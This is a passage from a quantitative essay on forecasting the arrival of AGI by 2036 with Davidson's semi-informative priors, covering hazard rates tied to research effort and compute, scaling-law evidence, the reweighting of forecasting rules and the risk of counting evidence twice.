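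A forecaster who finds both positions plausible might divide their belief between the constant-rate rule and a rival. Davidson does this with his own set of rules, and illustrates it with a button that, depending on a coin toss, makes a popping sound on either 80% or 1% of presses. After one silent press, the chance that it is the 80% button falls from 50% to 17%. He shows that someone who refused to change the weights would give inconsistent probabilities and could lose money on a series of bets whatever happened. Non-arrival can change the weights on his rules because each rule assigns it a probability, but FrontierMath scores cannot, since none of the rules assigns a probability to any score.

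Somebody therefore has to supply that probability. Keeping the constant-rate rule and adding a ratio chosen by judgement makes the judgement easy to see. For example, a person who accepts the baseline and believes there is an even chance of AGI by 2036 has to defend a ratio of 37. The critics can fairly answer that a ratio this large almost entirely determines the forecast, and that a forecaster able to defend it must already have some view of how AI research leads to AGI. Making that view explicit would produce a different model, in which the chance of success changes as the research does.

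## Hazard rates that rise with research effort and compute

The calendar-year rule gives a year of failure in 1957, when perhaps ten people worked on AI, the same weight as one in 2026. The obvious correction is to make the chance of success depend on the amount of work being done. Understanding why the hazard rate falls when the underlying rate is constant helps show what this correction changes.

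### Why a constant rate looks like a falling one

Suppose AGI arrives at a constant rate of either 2% or 0.1% a year, and in 1956 a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. The forecaster's hazard rate starts at their average, 1.05%. The chance of 70 years passing without AGI is 25% under the high rate and 93% under the low one. After those 70 years, the probability of the high rate has dropped from 50% to 21%, and the forecaster's hazard rate has dropped to 0.5%. As in Davidson's rule, this drop is a change in the forecaster's estimate of a constant rate.

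Several analysts fitted curves to the success of AI agents on tasks of different lengths and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail in each successive minute of a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. Demographers have known this effect for decades. Running the same task many times can separate the two explanations. Nobody can rerun the history of AI, so 70 years without AGI cannot show whether the underlying rate of arrival was constant or rising, and a forecaster who wants to use a rising rate has to assume it.

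### Tying the rate to effort

Let the hazard rate at time t be L × g(t), where g(t) is the effort going into AI each year and L is the unknown amount that each unit of effort adds to it. For a given L, the probability of no AGI by time t is e^(−L G(t)), where G(t) is the total effort since the start.

The convenient prior for L is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to L^(a−1) e^(−bL) and whose average is a/b. It does for continuous rates what the beta distribution does for yearly chances, and a again works like a number of virtual successes. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the record gives

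L^(a−1) e^(−bL) × e^(−L G(t)) = L^(a−1) e^(−(b + G(t))L).

This is another gamma distribution, with b + G(t) in place of b, so the average of L is now a/(b + G(t)). The hazard rate is that average times current effort:

h(t) = a g(t)/(b + G(t)).

With constant effort of 1 a year, a = 1 and b = 300, the formula becomes 1/(300 + t), which is the baseline rule. When effort grows, the larger numerator raises the hazard, while the accumulated failures in the denominator lower it. The hazard rises whenever the growth rate of effort is greater than g(t)/(b + G(t)), which equals h(t)/a. With a = 1, this threshold is the hazard rate itself, so at a hazard of 0.27%, effort has to grow by more than 0.27% a year.

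Take effort that grows 10% a year, continuously compounded, and set the hazard at the end of 2026, year 70, to the baseline's 1/370. The next ten years then contain as much effort as (e − 1)/0.1, or 17.2, years at the current level. With a = 1, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

17.2/(370 + 17.2) = 4.4%,

compared with 10/380, or 2.6%, if effort stays flat. The hazard reaches 0.70% at the end of 2036, passes 5% in 2062 and levels off at 10% a year. It stops rising because cumulative effort eventually grows as fast as current effort, so each year's failure cancels the gain from that year's growth. The ceiling is always a times the growth rate.

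| Growth of effort per year (continuous) | Effort in 2027–2036, in years at the 2026 level | AGI by 2036 | Hazard rate at end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 5% | 13 | 3.4% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 17 | 4.4% | 0.70% |
| 20% | 32 | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| 35% (doubles every two years) | 89 | 19% | 7.0% |
| 69% (doubles every year) | 1,476 | 80% | 55% |

All these figures depend on fixing today's hazard at 1/370, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. With 10% growth, it implies that a forecaster in 1956 gave AGI only a 2.7% chance of arriving in the first 70 years, whereas the baseline rule gave it 19%. If we instead keep Davidson's own judgement of a 25% chance in the first hundred years of effort, today's hazard is 1/613 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.7%, almost exactly the baseline. By the end of 2056, however, the growing-effort model gives 24% and the baseline rule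 7.5%. Growth in effort moves probability from the early decades to the middle of this century, and 2036 happens to fall near the point where the two models agree.

### Davidson's research and compute trials

Davidson considered this model, in which every researcher-year is a trial, and rejected it. If research effort grows exponentially, the model concentrates the forecast in a narrow band of years. In the 10% example, someone using it in 1956 would have put half the probability between 2051 and 2073, which is strangely precise for someone who claims to have no idea how hard AGI is. And after a million years of growing effort without AGI, the model would still put the chance of AGI in the next year at its ceiling.

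His preferred trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He derives it from a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δ r(t) A^φ,

where A is the level of AI technology, r(t) is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research: above zero it makes new advances easier, and below zero harder. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating gives

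A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) = δR(t),

where R(t) is the total of researcher-years. Solving for A gives A = kR^m, with k a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ).

This step requires φ to be less than 1. Davidson infers this from the twentieth century, when research workforces grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate. If φ had been 1 or more, the extra researchers would have made that rate climb. Finally, he assumes that every 1% improvement in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Since a 1% increase in R always raises A by the same percentage (2.01% if φ is 0.5), every 1% increase in R is also as likely to produce AGI as any other.

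In the notation of the gamma model, Davidson replaces cumulative effort with its logarithm. If the number of researchers grows 11% a year for long enough, the cumulative total also grows 11% a year, which is equivalent to about 10.5 successive increases of 1%. The number of trials per year is therefore constant, and the hazard falls slowly, as it does with calendar years. Faster steady growth makes the hazard higher, but only accelerating growth can make it rise over time.

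To decide how much higher, Davidson compares AI's growth with that of a typical research field. For the typical field he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth of the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014, and he assumes that his calendar-year probabilities are right for a field growing at that pace. For AI he uses 11%, based on counts of published papers. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 trials. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 failed trials and the 16 years to 2036 as 40 more, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, double the calendar-year result.

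When trials are defined by compute, the amount of computation used in training, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson counted one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. He based this on an OpenAI study, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute, in a period when total researcher-years doubled roughly once. He then assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036 and that the most expensive training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion by the end of that period. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 was 7% at the lower spending level and about 13% at the higher one.

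| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020. His central 15% for compute is higher than either 7% or 13% because he averaged that method with three others based on biology. The first gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time training uses as much computation as a child's brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The second uses the computation in all of animal evolution instead, about 10^41, and ignores failures below 10^21. The third gives every tenfold increase from 10^21 to 10^41 the same initial probability. Unlike in Davidson's other rules, each failure then raises the chance of AGI at the next tenfold increase, because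 fewer increases remain in which it could arrive. This third method gave the highest figure, 22%.

### How fast the inputs have grown since 2020

Updating the researcher-year rule to the end of 2026, still with 11% growth, gives a 5.0% probability of AGI by 2036, about twice the baseline figure. But 11% now looks low. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) reports that the number of machine-learning papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 by March 2025. If research effort has doubled every two years since 2020 and keeps doing so until 2036, Davidson's rule gives about 14%. If growth instead drops back to 11% a year from now on, the rule gives about 8%. Paper counts and staff numbers are crude measures of research effort, since many of OpenAI's new staff sell products, but Davidson's own growth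 rate also came from counting papers.

Counting people may understate the growth in research effort. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents that write code, valued at the prices customers pay. AP (2026), reporting on an independent analysis, put Anthropic's pace of AI development at around twice that of a year before. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for such estimates. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

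Suppose AI assistance made effective research effort double every year through 2036. The chance of AGI by then would be about 20% under Davidson's rule, assuming 11% annual growth up to 2026, and 80% if every researcher-year counted equally. One year's doubling at one company is weak evidence for that projection, but the gap between 20% and 80% comes entirely from the assumption about diminishing returns, which data on the size of the effort can't test.

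Spending on compute has exceeded Davidson's cautious assumption. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The latter is about $100 million a day, the cost of the largest training run of 2036 in Davidson's cautious scenario. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. However, these are company totals, covering everything from experiments to answering customers' questions, whereas Davidson bases his trials on the largest single run.

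Individual training runs have grown more slowly. GPT-3, the largest in 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26. Reaching 10^26 from GPT-3 in six years takes growth of 2.6 times a year, so these models are close to or below the higher of Davidson's two scenarios, which imply growth of 1.6 and 2.5 times a year. The fourfold yearly growth that 80,000 Hours gives for the deep-learning era would have led to about 10^27. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also says that public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high.

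If training compute starts at 10^26 and triples every year, the compute rule gives a 9.1% chance of AGI by 2036. Another company may have used ten times that much to train a model, but that would change the estimate by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The estimate depends much more on how long the growth lasts.

There are reasons to think growth in compute will slow. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and a stock cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it. The leading developers have outpaced the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that together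 they still have less than half, and expects their growth to depend more on total chip production as their share rises.

80,000 Hours describes a sharper slowdown. AI already uses about half of the most advanced chip-making capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Once AI uses the rest, AI chip output can grow only as fast as new factories open, and those factories need machines made by a single Dutch firm, ASML. From 2029, world chip production might then rise by 20% a year and chip efficiency by 30%, which would multiply compute by about 1.5 each year. If compute triples in both 2027 and 2028 and then grows at that rate, the compute rule gives 4.7%, about half its figure for uninterrupted tripling. The method that spreads probability evenly over tenfold increases gives 12% on the same path.

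### Multiplying the hazard by a progress index

Researchers, chips and money are inputs, and a forecaster may care more about what the resulting systems can do. Medical statisticians have a standard way to include such information, the proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀ × e^(βx(t)).

In a study of heart disease, x might be blood pressure, and β would determine how much each extra point multiplies the death rate. For AGI, x would be an index of AI progress. If the index rises steadily, the hazard multiplier grows exponentially, and the formulas for growing effort apply unchanged.

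Heart researchers estimate β by comparing patients who died with patients who lived. Forecasters can't make that comparison for AGI because it has never arrived. The probability of seeing no AGI so far is e^(−H), where H is all the hazard accumulated since 1956, so anything that shrinks H makes the record more probable. If the index started at zero and has gone up since, a smaller β always fits better, and the best fit is minus infinity. A forecaster who took this fit literally would conclude that progress makes AGI less likely, simply because there has been progress and no AGI.

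β therefore has to come from a prior, and it almost entirely determines the forecast. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 12 points above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025. Suppose the best score keeps rising by 12 points a year and today's hazard is 1/370. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.3% if every 12 points raise the hazard by 10%, 27% if they raise it by 50%, and 80% if they double it. The scores provide no evidence for one multiplier over the others.

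The date when the hazard starts to grow matters almost as much. Setting the hazard to 1/370 today assumes that past progress has not moved it from the baseline rule's value, and counts only future progress. A forecaster who instead set it to 1/364 at the end of 2020 and doubled it each year would now have a hazard of 14%.

The choice of index is also a problem, because the model assumes that a point means the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. For Anthropic's models, Kaplan has published pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. An index based on this loss would leave out any gains from reinforcement learning, so it could miss much of the recent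 acceleration.

It might be possible to estimate β from other technologies. This would require a comparable progress index for each one up to its arrival, and a sample that includes failed projects. Differences in difficulty would also bias the estimate. Easy inventions arrive while their index is still low, so those that remain at high values are mostly hard, and progress would seem to matter less than it does.

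Some modellers choose the coefficient to match a judgement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a hazard that grows exponentially with AI capability, though the hazard is of a catastrophe and not of AGI arriving. It sets the scale so that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, sets the shape to match another chosen target, and describes the result as an illustrative scenario. Similarly, if a forecaster starts with an AGI hazard of 1/370 today and wants a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, the multiplier has to grow by 70% a year. This is useful for finding out what the forecaster's 50% implies, but the coefficient can't be evidence for the 50% because it was derived from it.

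### A hazard that is high now and falls later

Many people who follow AI expect the chance of AGI to be unusually high for the next few years and then to decline. 80,000 Hours argues that powerful AI is most likely to appear while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest. If AI that can contribute to AI research does not exist before 2028–2032, it expects the annual chance of reaching it to fall substantially. It puts the chance of transformative systems at roughly 40% in the next few years and another 30% after that but before 2036, though it says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. If "the next few years" ends with 2029, the hazard is about 16% a year through 2029 and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035.

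Such a decline could happen because the growth of inputs slows, or because current methods turn out to be insufficient, in which case each year without AGI makes a forecaster more pessimistic about them. The second mechanism requires no change in the inputs and works like the example with rates of 2% and 0.1%.

The table shows the hazard rate at the start of each year under four models. The two compute columns start at the baseline rate of 1/370, and in both, compute triples in 2027 and again in 2028, then grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. In the last column, current methods have a 50% chance of being sufficient. If they are, the hazard rate is 30% a year, and otherwise it is 1/370.

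| Start of year | Calendar-year rule | Compute, equal chance per 1% increase | Compute, equal chance per operation | Current methods may fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 2029 | 0.27% | 0.10% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 2033 | 0.27% | 0.10% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| 2037 | 0.26% | 0.10% | 25% | 1.7% |
| AGI by end of 2036 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 60% | 49% |

The compute columns assume the same slowdown but move in opposite directions. If every 1% increase in compute has the same chance of producing AGI, the hazard follows the growth rate and drops by almost two-thirds as soon as growth slows. If every operation has the same chance, the hazard keeps rising, because a smaller percentage increase on a much larger base still adds more computation each year than the year before. The argument that a slowdown in inputs will lower the hazard therefore depends on strongly diminishing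 returns. Davidson makes a reasonable case for them, and 80,000 Hours similarly says that each discovery makes the next one harder. But diminishing returns don't make today's hazard high. With the same slowdown, the compute rule that starts from 1/370 ends below the baseline figure.

The high starting point has to come from another source, which in the last column is the assumption that current methods have an even chance of being enough. Evidence about AI systems might justify that assumption. A forecaster who starts from the calendar-year rule's 0.8% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 82 to reach 40%.

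Skeptics of the rise and fall mainly object that the hazard would drop less abruptly than some people expect. New computing centres take time to fill with useful experiments, and an idea can take years to show its full consequences, so the effects of a boom should continue well after it ends. The last column also has no sudden drop, because a forecaster who doesn't know how quickly a sufficient method would succeed can't rule it out on a particular date. 80,000 Hours also expects a gradual slowdown, but says it might not happen, because trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for more factories and power stations, and AI systems could take over from human researchers.

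People who hold this view have to lower their estimates a lot if AGI doesn't arrive. In the last column, six more years without AGI cut the hazard by 70%. Someone who now gives AGI a 15% chance per year because current methods look promising should be prepared to give it less than 5% at the start of 2033, unless that year's systems give new reasons for confidence.

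## Scaling results and the choice of what counts as a trial

At the end of 2020, Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% rise in total research, and 15% if it is a 1% rise in the largest training compute. A forecaster who cannot choose between these definitions can weight each estimate by the probability that its definition is right, then average them. Equal weights give 9%. Evidence about AI systems can then change the weights without changing the definitions. Scaling research is the obvious evidence to use, since it measures how performance depends on compute, data and algorithms.

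### Updating the weights on non-arrival

The weights have to change even if nobody looks at any AI system. Davidson shows this with another version of his button example. One theory gives each press a 50% chance of making a sound, and the other gives it no chance. Alex thinks the theories are equally likely and refuses to revise that view, so he should put the chance of ever hearing a sound at no more than 50%. But with fixed weights he gives every press a 25% chance, which makes the chance of a sound in the first three presses 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Three presses can't be more likely to produce a sound than an unlimited number. If Alex instead lowers his weight on the first theory after each silent press, the chance for three presses is 44%, which is below the 50% limit.

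Each year without AGI moves weight away from the rules that made early success probable. Davidson starts with equal weights on two rules, one of which is the calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Second rule | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights | Weight on second rule in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 6.1% | 5.9% | 44% |
| Compute, one doubling worth one doubling of research | 13% | 8.3% | 23% |
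| Compute, based on animal evolution, with a very late start | 13% | 14% | 55% |

The second row shows the largest change. The calendar-year rule gave an 82% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, and this compute rule gave roughly 25%, because the largest training run had grown so much since 1956. The weight rises in the last row because a rule that starts counting very late counts almost no failures.

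### Adding the scaling data

Davidson stops there, since his forecaster knows nothing about how AI systems perform. Bayes' theorem needs another factor once the forecaster does:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(non-arrival | rule) × P(scaling data | rule, non-arrival).

In the second row of the table, if scaling data were about 3.3 times as probable under the compute rule as under the calendar-year rule, the weights would return to 50% each, cancelling the effect of 64 years without AGI.

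The forecaster can't calculate the last factor without a further assumption, because the rules assign probabilities only to the arrival of AGI. The usual assumption is that the input that drives the arrival of AGI also drives measurable progress before it. Under the compute rule, performance should then depend on training compute, regardless of the year. Under the researcher-year rule, it should depend on accumulated research, and under the calendar-year rule, it should improve over time regardless of spending.

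This link could easily be false. Text prediction might improve smoothly with compute while AGI requires an idea that compute does not supply. Suppose that, if the link holds, the scaling data had a 50% chance under the compute rule and 5% under the others, a ratio of 10. If the link fails, the data had a 20% chance under every rule. A forecaster who gives the link a 50% chance of holding then assigns the data a probability of 35% under the compute rule and 12.5% under the others, which lowers the ratio to 2.8. If the rules started with equal weights, this update raises the average from 9% to 11%.

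Much of the available data also can't distinguish between the rules, because years, researchers and compute have all increased together since 1956. A chart of improving scores looks much the same against any of them. The useful cases are those where some inputs change while others stay about the same, such as models of different sizes built with the same methods, or models from different years trained with similar compute.

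### A ceiling on what reweighting can do

Take the ratio of 10 at face value. Equal weights become 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12, and the average is

(4 + 8 + 10 × 15)/12 = 13.5%.

The table repeats this for other ratios. Its last column uses the rules as they stand at the end of 2026: 2.6% for calendar years, 5.0% for researcher-years with 11% growth, and 9.1% for compute that triples every year from 10^26 operations.

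| Ratio in favour of compute | Weight on compute | AGI by 2036, as of end 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of end 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 11% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 83% | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 98% | 14.8% | 9.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 15% | 9.1% |

However strong the scaling evidence is, reweighting these three rules cannot raise the 2026 forecast above 9.1%, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. A ratio of 10 already produces most of the possible increase. Someone who thinks that scaling results justify 30% has to change part of a rule, such as the first-trial probability or the definition of a trial, or add another rule.

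For this reason, the list of rules matters a great deal. A fourth rule might put AGI by 2036 at 60%, as a model can if it gives every operation of compute the same chance of producing AGI. Even if this rule has a weight of only 1%, evidence ten times as probable under it as under the others raises the average from 6.1% to 11%, which is above the old ceiling. A forecaster can therefore spend a long time estimating the ratio and still get a result that depends on a rule whose 1% weight was chosen with little thought.

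### What scaling research has found

The case for compute trials looked strongest in the early 2020s. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls along a smooth power law as compute grows. In their fit, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Two years later a team at DeepMind separated the effects of model size and training data:

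loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of text, E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. They concluded that the largest models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. Both laws describe models built with broadly fixed methods, so they isolate the effect of scale well. They say nothing about how fast the methods themselves improve, because that improvement would change the constants.

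*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extended such formulas to let better algorithms substitute for extra compute. It found that algorithms had improved quickly, but that growth in compute had contributed more to performance over the period studied. A forecaster relying on the research available at that point had good reason to favour the compute rule.

The later evidence is harder to classify. Pretraining is certainly still producing gains. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published a record of the company's pretraining results since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that they are key to understanding progress in AI. Raschka (2026) took the record as evidence that, as his title puts it, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted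 two straight lines to the loss on code from OpenAI's codebase. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

A faster fall in loss need not mean an equally faster gain in ability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that METR found no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The article also gives several older models' pretraining losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index. These figures show how much reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, can add to ability.

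| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better loss. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so models with equal pretraining loss may have used different amounts of compute in total. These comparisons are therefore evidence against loss as a measure of ability, but not by themselves against a rule based on all the compute in a training run.

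Other measures also suggest that reinforcement learning is important. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and bending curves to four measures of capability and tested each fit on data left out of it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. If both companies were adopting the same technique at different times, each doubling was a one-time increase, and forecasters should be slow to extrapolate further doublings from it.

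Kaplan's December 2026 article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, bears most directly on Davidson's compute trial. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. As 机器之心 reports the argument, this makes total training compute a far worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. A developer might even stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer, and a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the count includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that, since the claim covers only "most" models, the largest may have used more.

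One company's record may not generalise. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese site IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying he believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. But the statement comes from people who know the actual compute figures, which outsiders have had to guess.

It also conflicts with the 2024 finding less than it seems to. If compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms make each operation 3 times as effective, algorithms account for 44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, from May 2025, puts overall algorithmic progress, including reinforcement learning, at about 4.5-fold a year. Combined with the 2.6-fold yearly growth in compute from GPT-3 to a 10^26 run, that raises algorithms' share to 61%. Fairly modest changes in two uncertain growth rates can therefore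 change whether compute or algorithms "dominate".

### Raw compute, effective compute or research

These results weaken the case for Davidson's stated rule, in which only the largest run counts. Suppose the early scaling laws justified a ratio of 10 in favour of raw compute, and the evidence since 2025 is five times less probable under that rule than under the other two. The net ratio is then 2, and the average at the end of 2026 is 6.5%, only slightly above the 5.6% from equal weights.

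Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, fits the recent evidence better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that if new software reaches a given level of capability with a third of the compute, it counts as a threefold gain. But the good fit is partly a matter of definition, because when a model improves without extra compute, this method attributes the improvement to algorithms and counts it as a rise in effective compute. The fit is therefore only weak evidence in favor of the measure.

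The two parts of effective compute are also difficult to separate, because many algorithms help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3. But at the 2025 scale, the new algorithms only match what the old ones would have done with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a gain of 2.5. The remaining factor of 1.3 appears only when the new algorithms are used in the larger run. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should use the smaller figure, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as weak evidence against projecting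 past algorithmic progress forward.

If algorithms are doing most of the work, researcher effort might seem the natural winner. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas succeed, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes innovations that take a great many operations to develop from others that take few but can only be tested on a lot of hardware at once. Kaplan likewise still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

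(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share drops below 50% after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic would have given its faster researchers.

In 2021, Davidson suggested a joint trial of this kind as future work, defining it as a 1% rise in a combined measure of labour and compute. It looks like the best match for what the companies have since disclosed, because it counts the compute spent on experiments and doesn't require any single run to grow. The next table compares the choices of trial, keeping Davidson's 1/300 and his conversion rates. In the first column of figures, compute triples every year, and in the second it triples in 2027 and 2028 and then grows 1.5-fold a year.

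| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, compute keeps tripling | AGI by 2036, compute slows from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more raw compute in the largest run | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 1% more effective compute | 18% | 15% |
| 1% more accumulated research, from labour and compute combined | 20% | 13% |

The effective-compute row assumes efficiency gains of 4.5-fold a year from 2021 to 2036. The combined row uses Tadepalli's exponents and assumes that the number of researchers doubles every two years and that combined effort grew 11% a year before 2027. All of these figures are rough. The 15% is probably too high for its own scenario, because algorithmic progress would presumably also slow if researchers had less compute for experiments. The 20% relies on Davidson's benchmark for a typical field, which counts only people. If laboratory equipment in other fields also grew quickly, AI's combined growth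 is less unusual than the calculation assumes, and the figure should be lower.

Either change moves the forecast further than any reweighting of the original rules could, because it assumes that more trials will happen in each future year. No scaling experiment has measured the chance that one of those trials produces AGI.

### Using the same evidence twice

A forecaster who chooses a rule today has already seen deep learning succeed. If they choose compute trials because of that success, multiplying the weight on those trials by a ratio for scaling data counts the success twice.

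Suppose a forecaster would have given 10% weight to compute and 45% to each of the other rules before seeing any scaling results. With the 2021 figures, the average is 6.9%. Scaling data with a ratio of 10 raises the weight on compute to 53% and the average to 10.7%. Now suppose the forecaster instead starts with 53% on compute because deep learning obviously works, and then applies the ratio of 10. The weight on compute becomes 92% and the average 14.3%. The forecaster has counted the same evidence twice, which multiplies the original odds on compute by 100 instead of 10.

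The same mistake can enter through the start date and the first-trial probability, where it can do more damage because no ceiling applies. Someone might start the clock at the end of 2012, on the grounds that serious progress began with deep learning, and raise the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 because deep learning has done so well. At the end of 2026 that gives 10/123, or 8.1%. Applying a likelihood ratio of 10 for the achievements of deep learning then produces 47%, while applying it to the baseline figure of 2.6% produces 21%. The later start contributes little to the error, since on its own it raises the baseline only to 3.1% and the final answer to 24%.

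A forecaster can choose a late start without double counting. Davidson's alternative start of 2000 is based on when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, which a forecaster could defend without knowing whether neural networks would work. He also cautions that anyone who set the first-trial probability with AI's fast-growing inputs in mind should lean towards the calendar-year rule, because the other two rules would count that growth again.

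One remedy is to set a cut-off date, choose the weights, first-trial probability and start date using only what people knew by then, and apply a likelihood only to later evidence. The alternative is to choose the rules with hindsight and give the evidence behind that choice a likelihood ratio of 1. In the example with 53% on compute, both methods give 10.7%.

Davidson published his weights in March 2021. He considered compute trials because of the claim that compute drives AI progress, and he based his conversion between compute and research on measured gains in algorithmic efficiency. His equal weights therefore already reflect some of the evidence up to 2020, and only results from after 2020 can safely change them. The cut-off is later for the effective-compute and combined trials, because their appeal comes largely from what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026. Those disclosures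 can't also count as evidence for giving these trials more weight.

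## Milestones reached and steps remaining

Under the rules described so far, a trial produces either AGI or nothing. Many people who follow AI instead picture AGI as a set of achievements, cross off the ones that exist, and ask how long the rest will take. Davidson built two models with this structure in 2021, though he did not cross off any achievements.

### Several goals, without a count of those achieved

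In Davidson's conjunctive model, AGI requires achieving several separate goals, all of which researchers have pursued since 1956. Each goal has its own unknown chance of success per year, and achieving one gives no information about the others. He argues that most definitions of AGI list jobs to automate, abilities such as vision and planning, or breakthroughs. A single-goal model is accurate only if everything on the list arrives at about the same time.

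With one virtual success, the chance of achieving one goal within N years is N/(g + N − 1), where 1/g is the first-trial probability. The chance of achieving all k goals is

[N/(g + N − 1)]^k.

Adding goals without changing g would make AGI less likely, so Davidson makes each goal easier as he adds more, keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. With two goals, each has a 50% chance over the century, and the first-trial probability for each is about 1/100, up from 1/300 with a single goal.

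| Number of goals | AGI by end of 1966, as of 1956 | AGI by 2036, as of end 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of end 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
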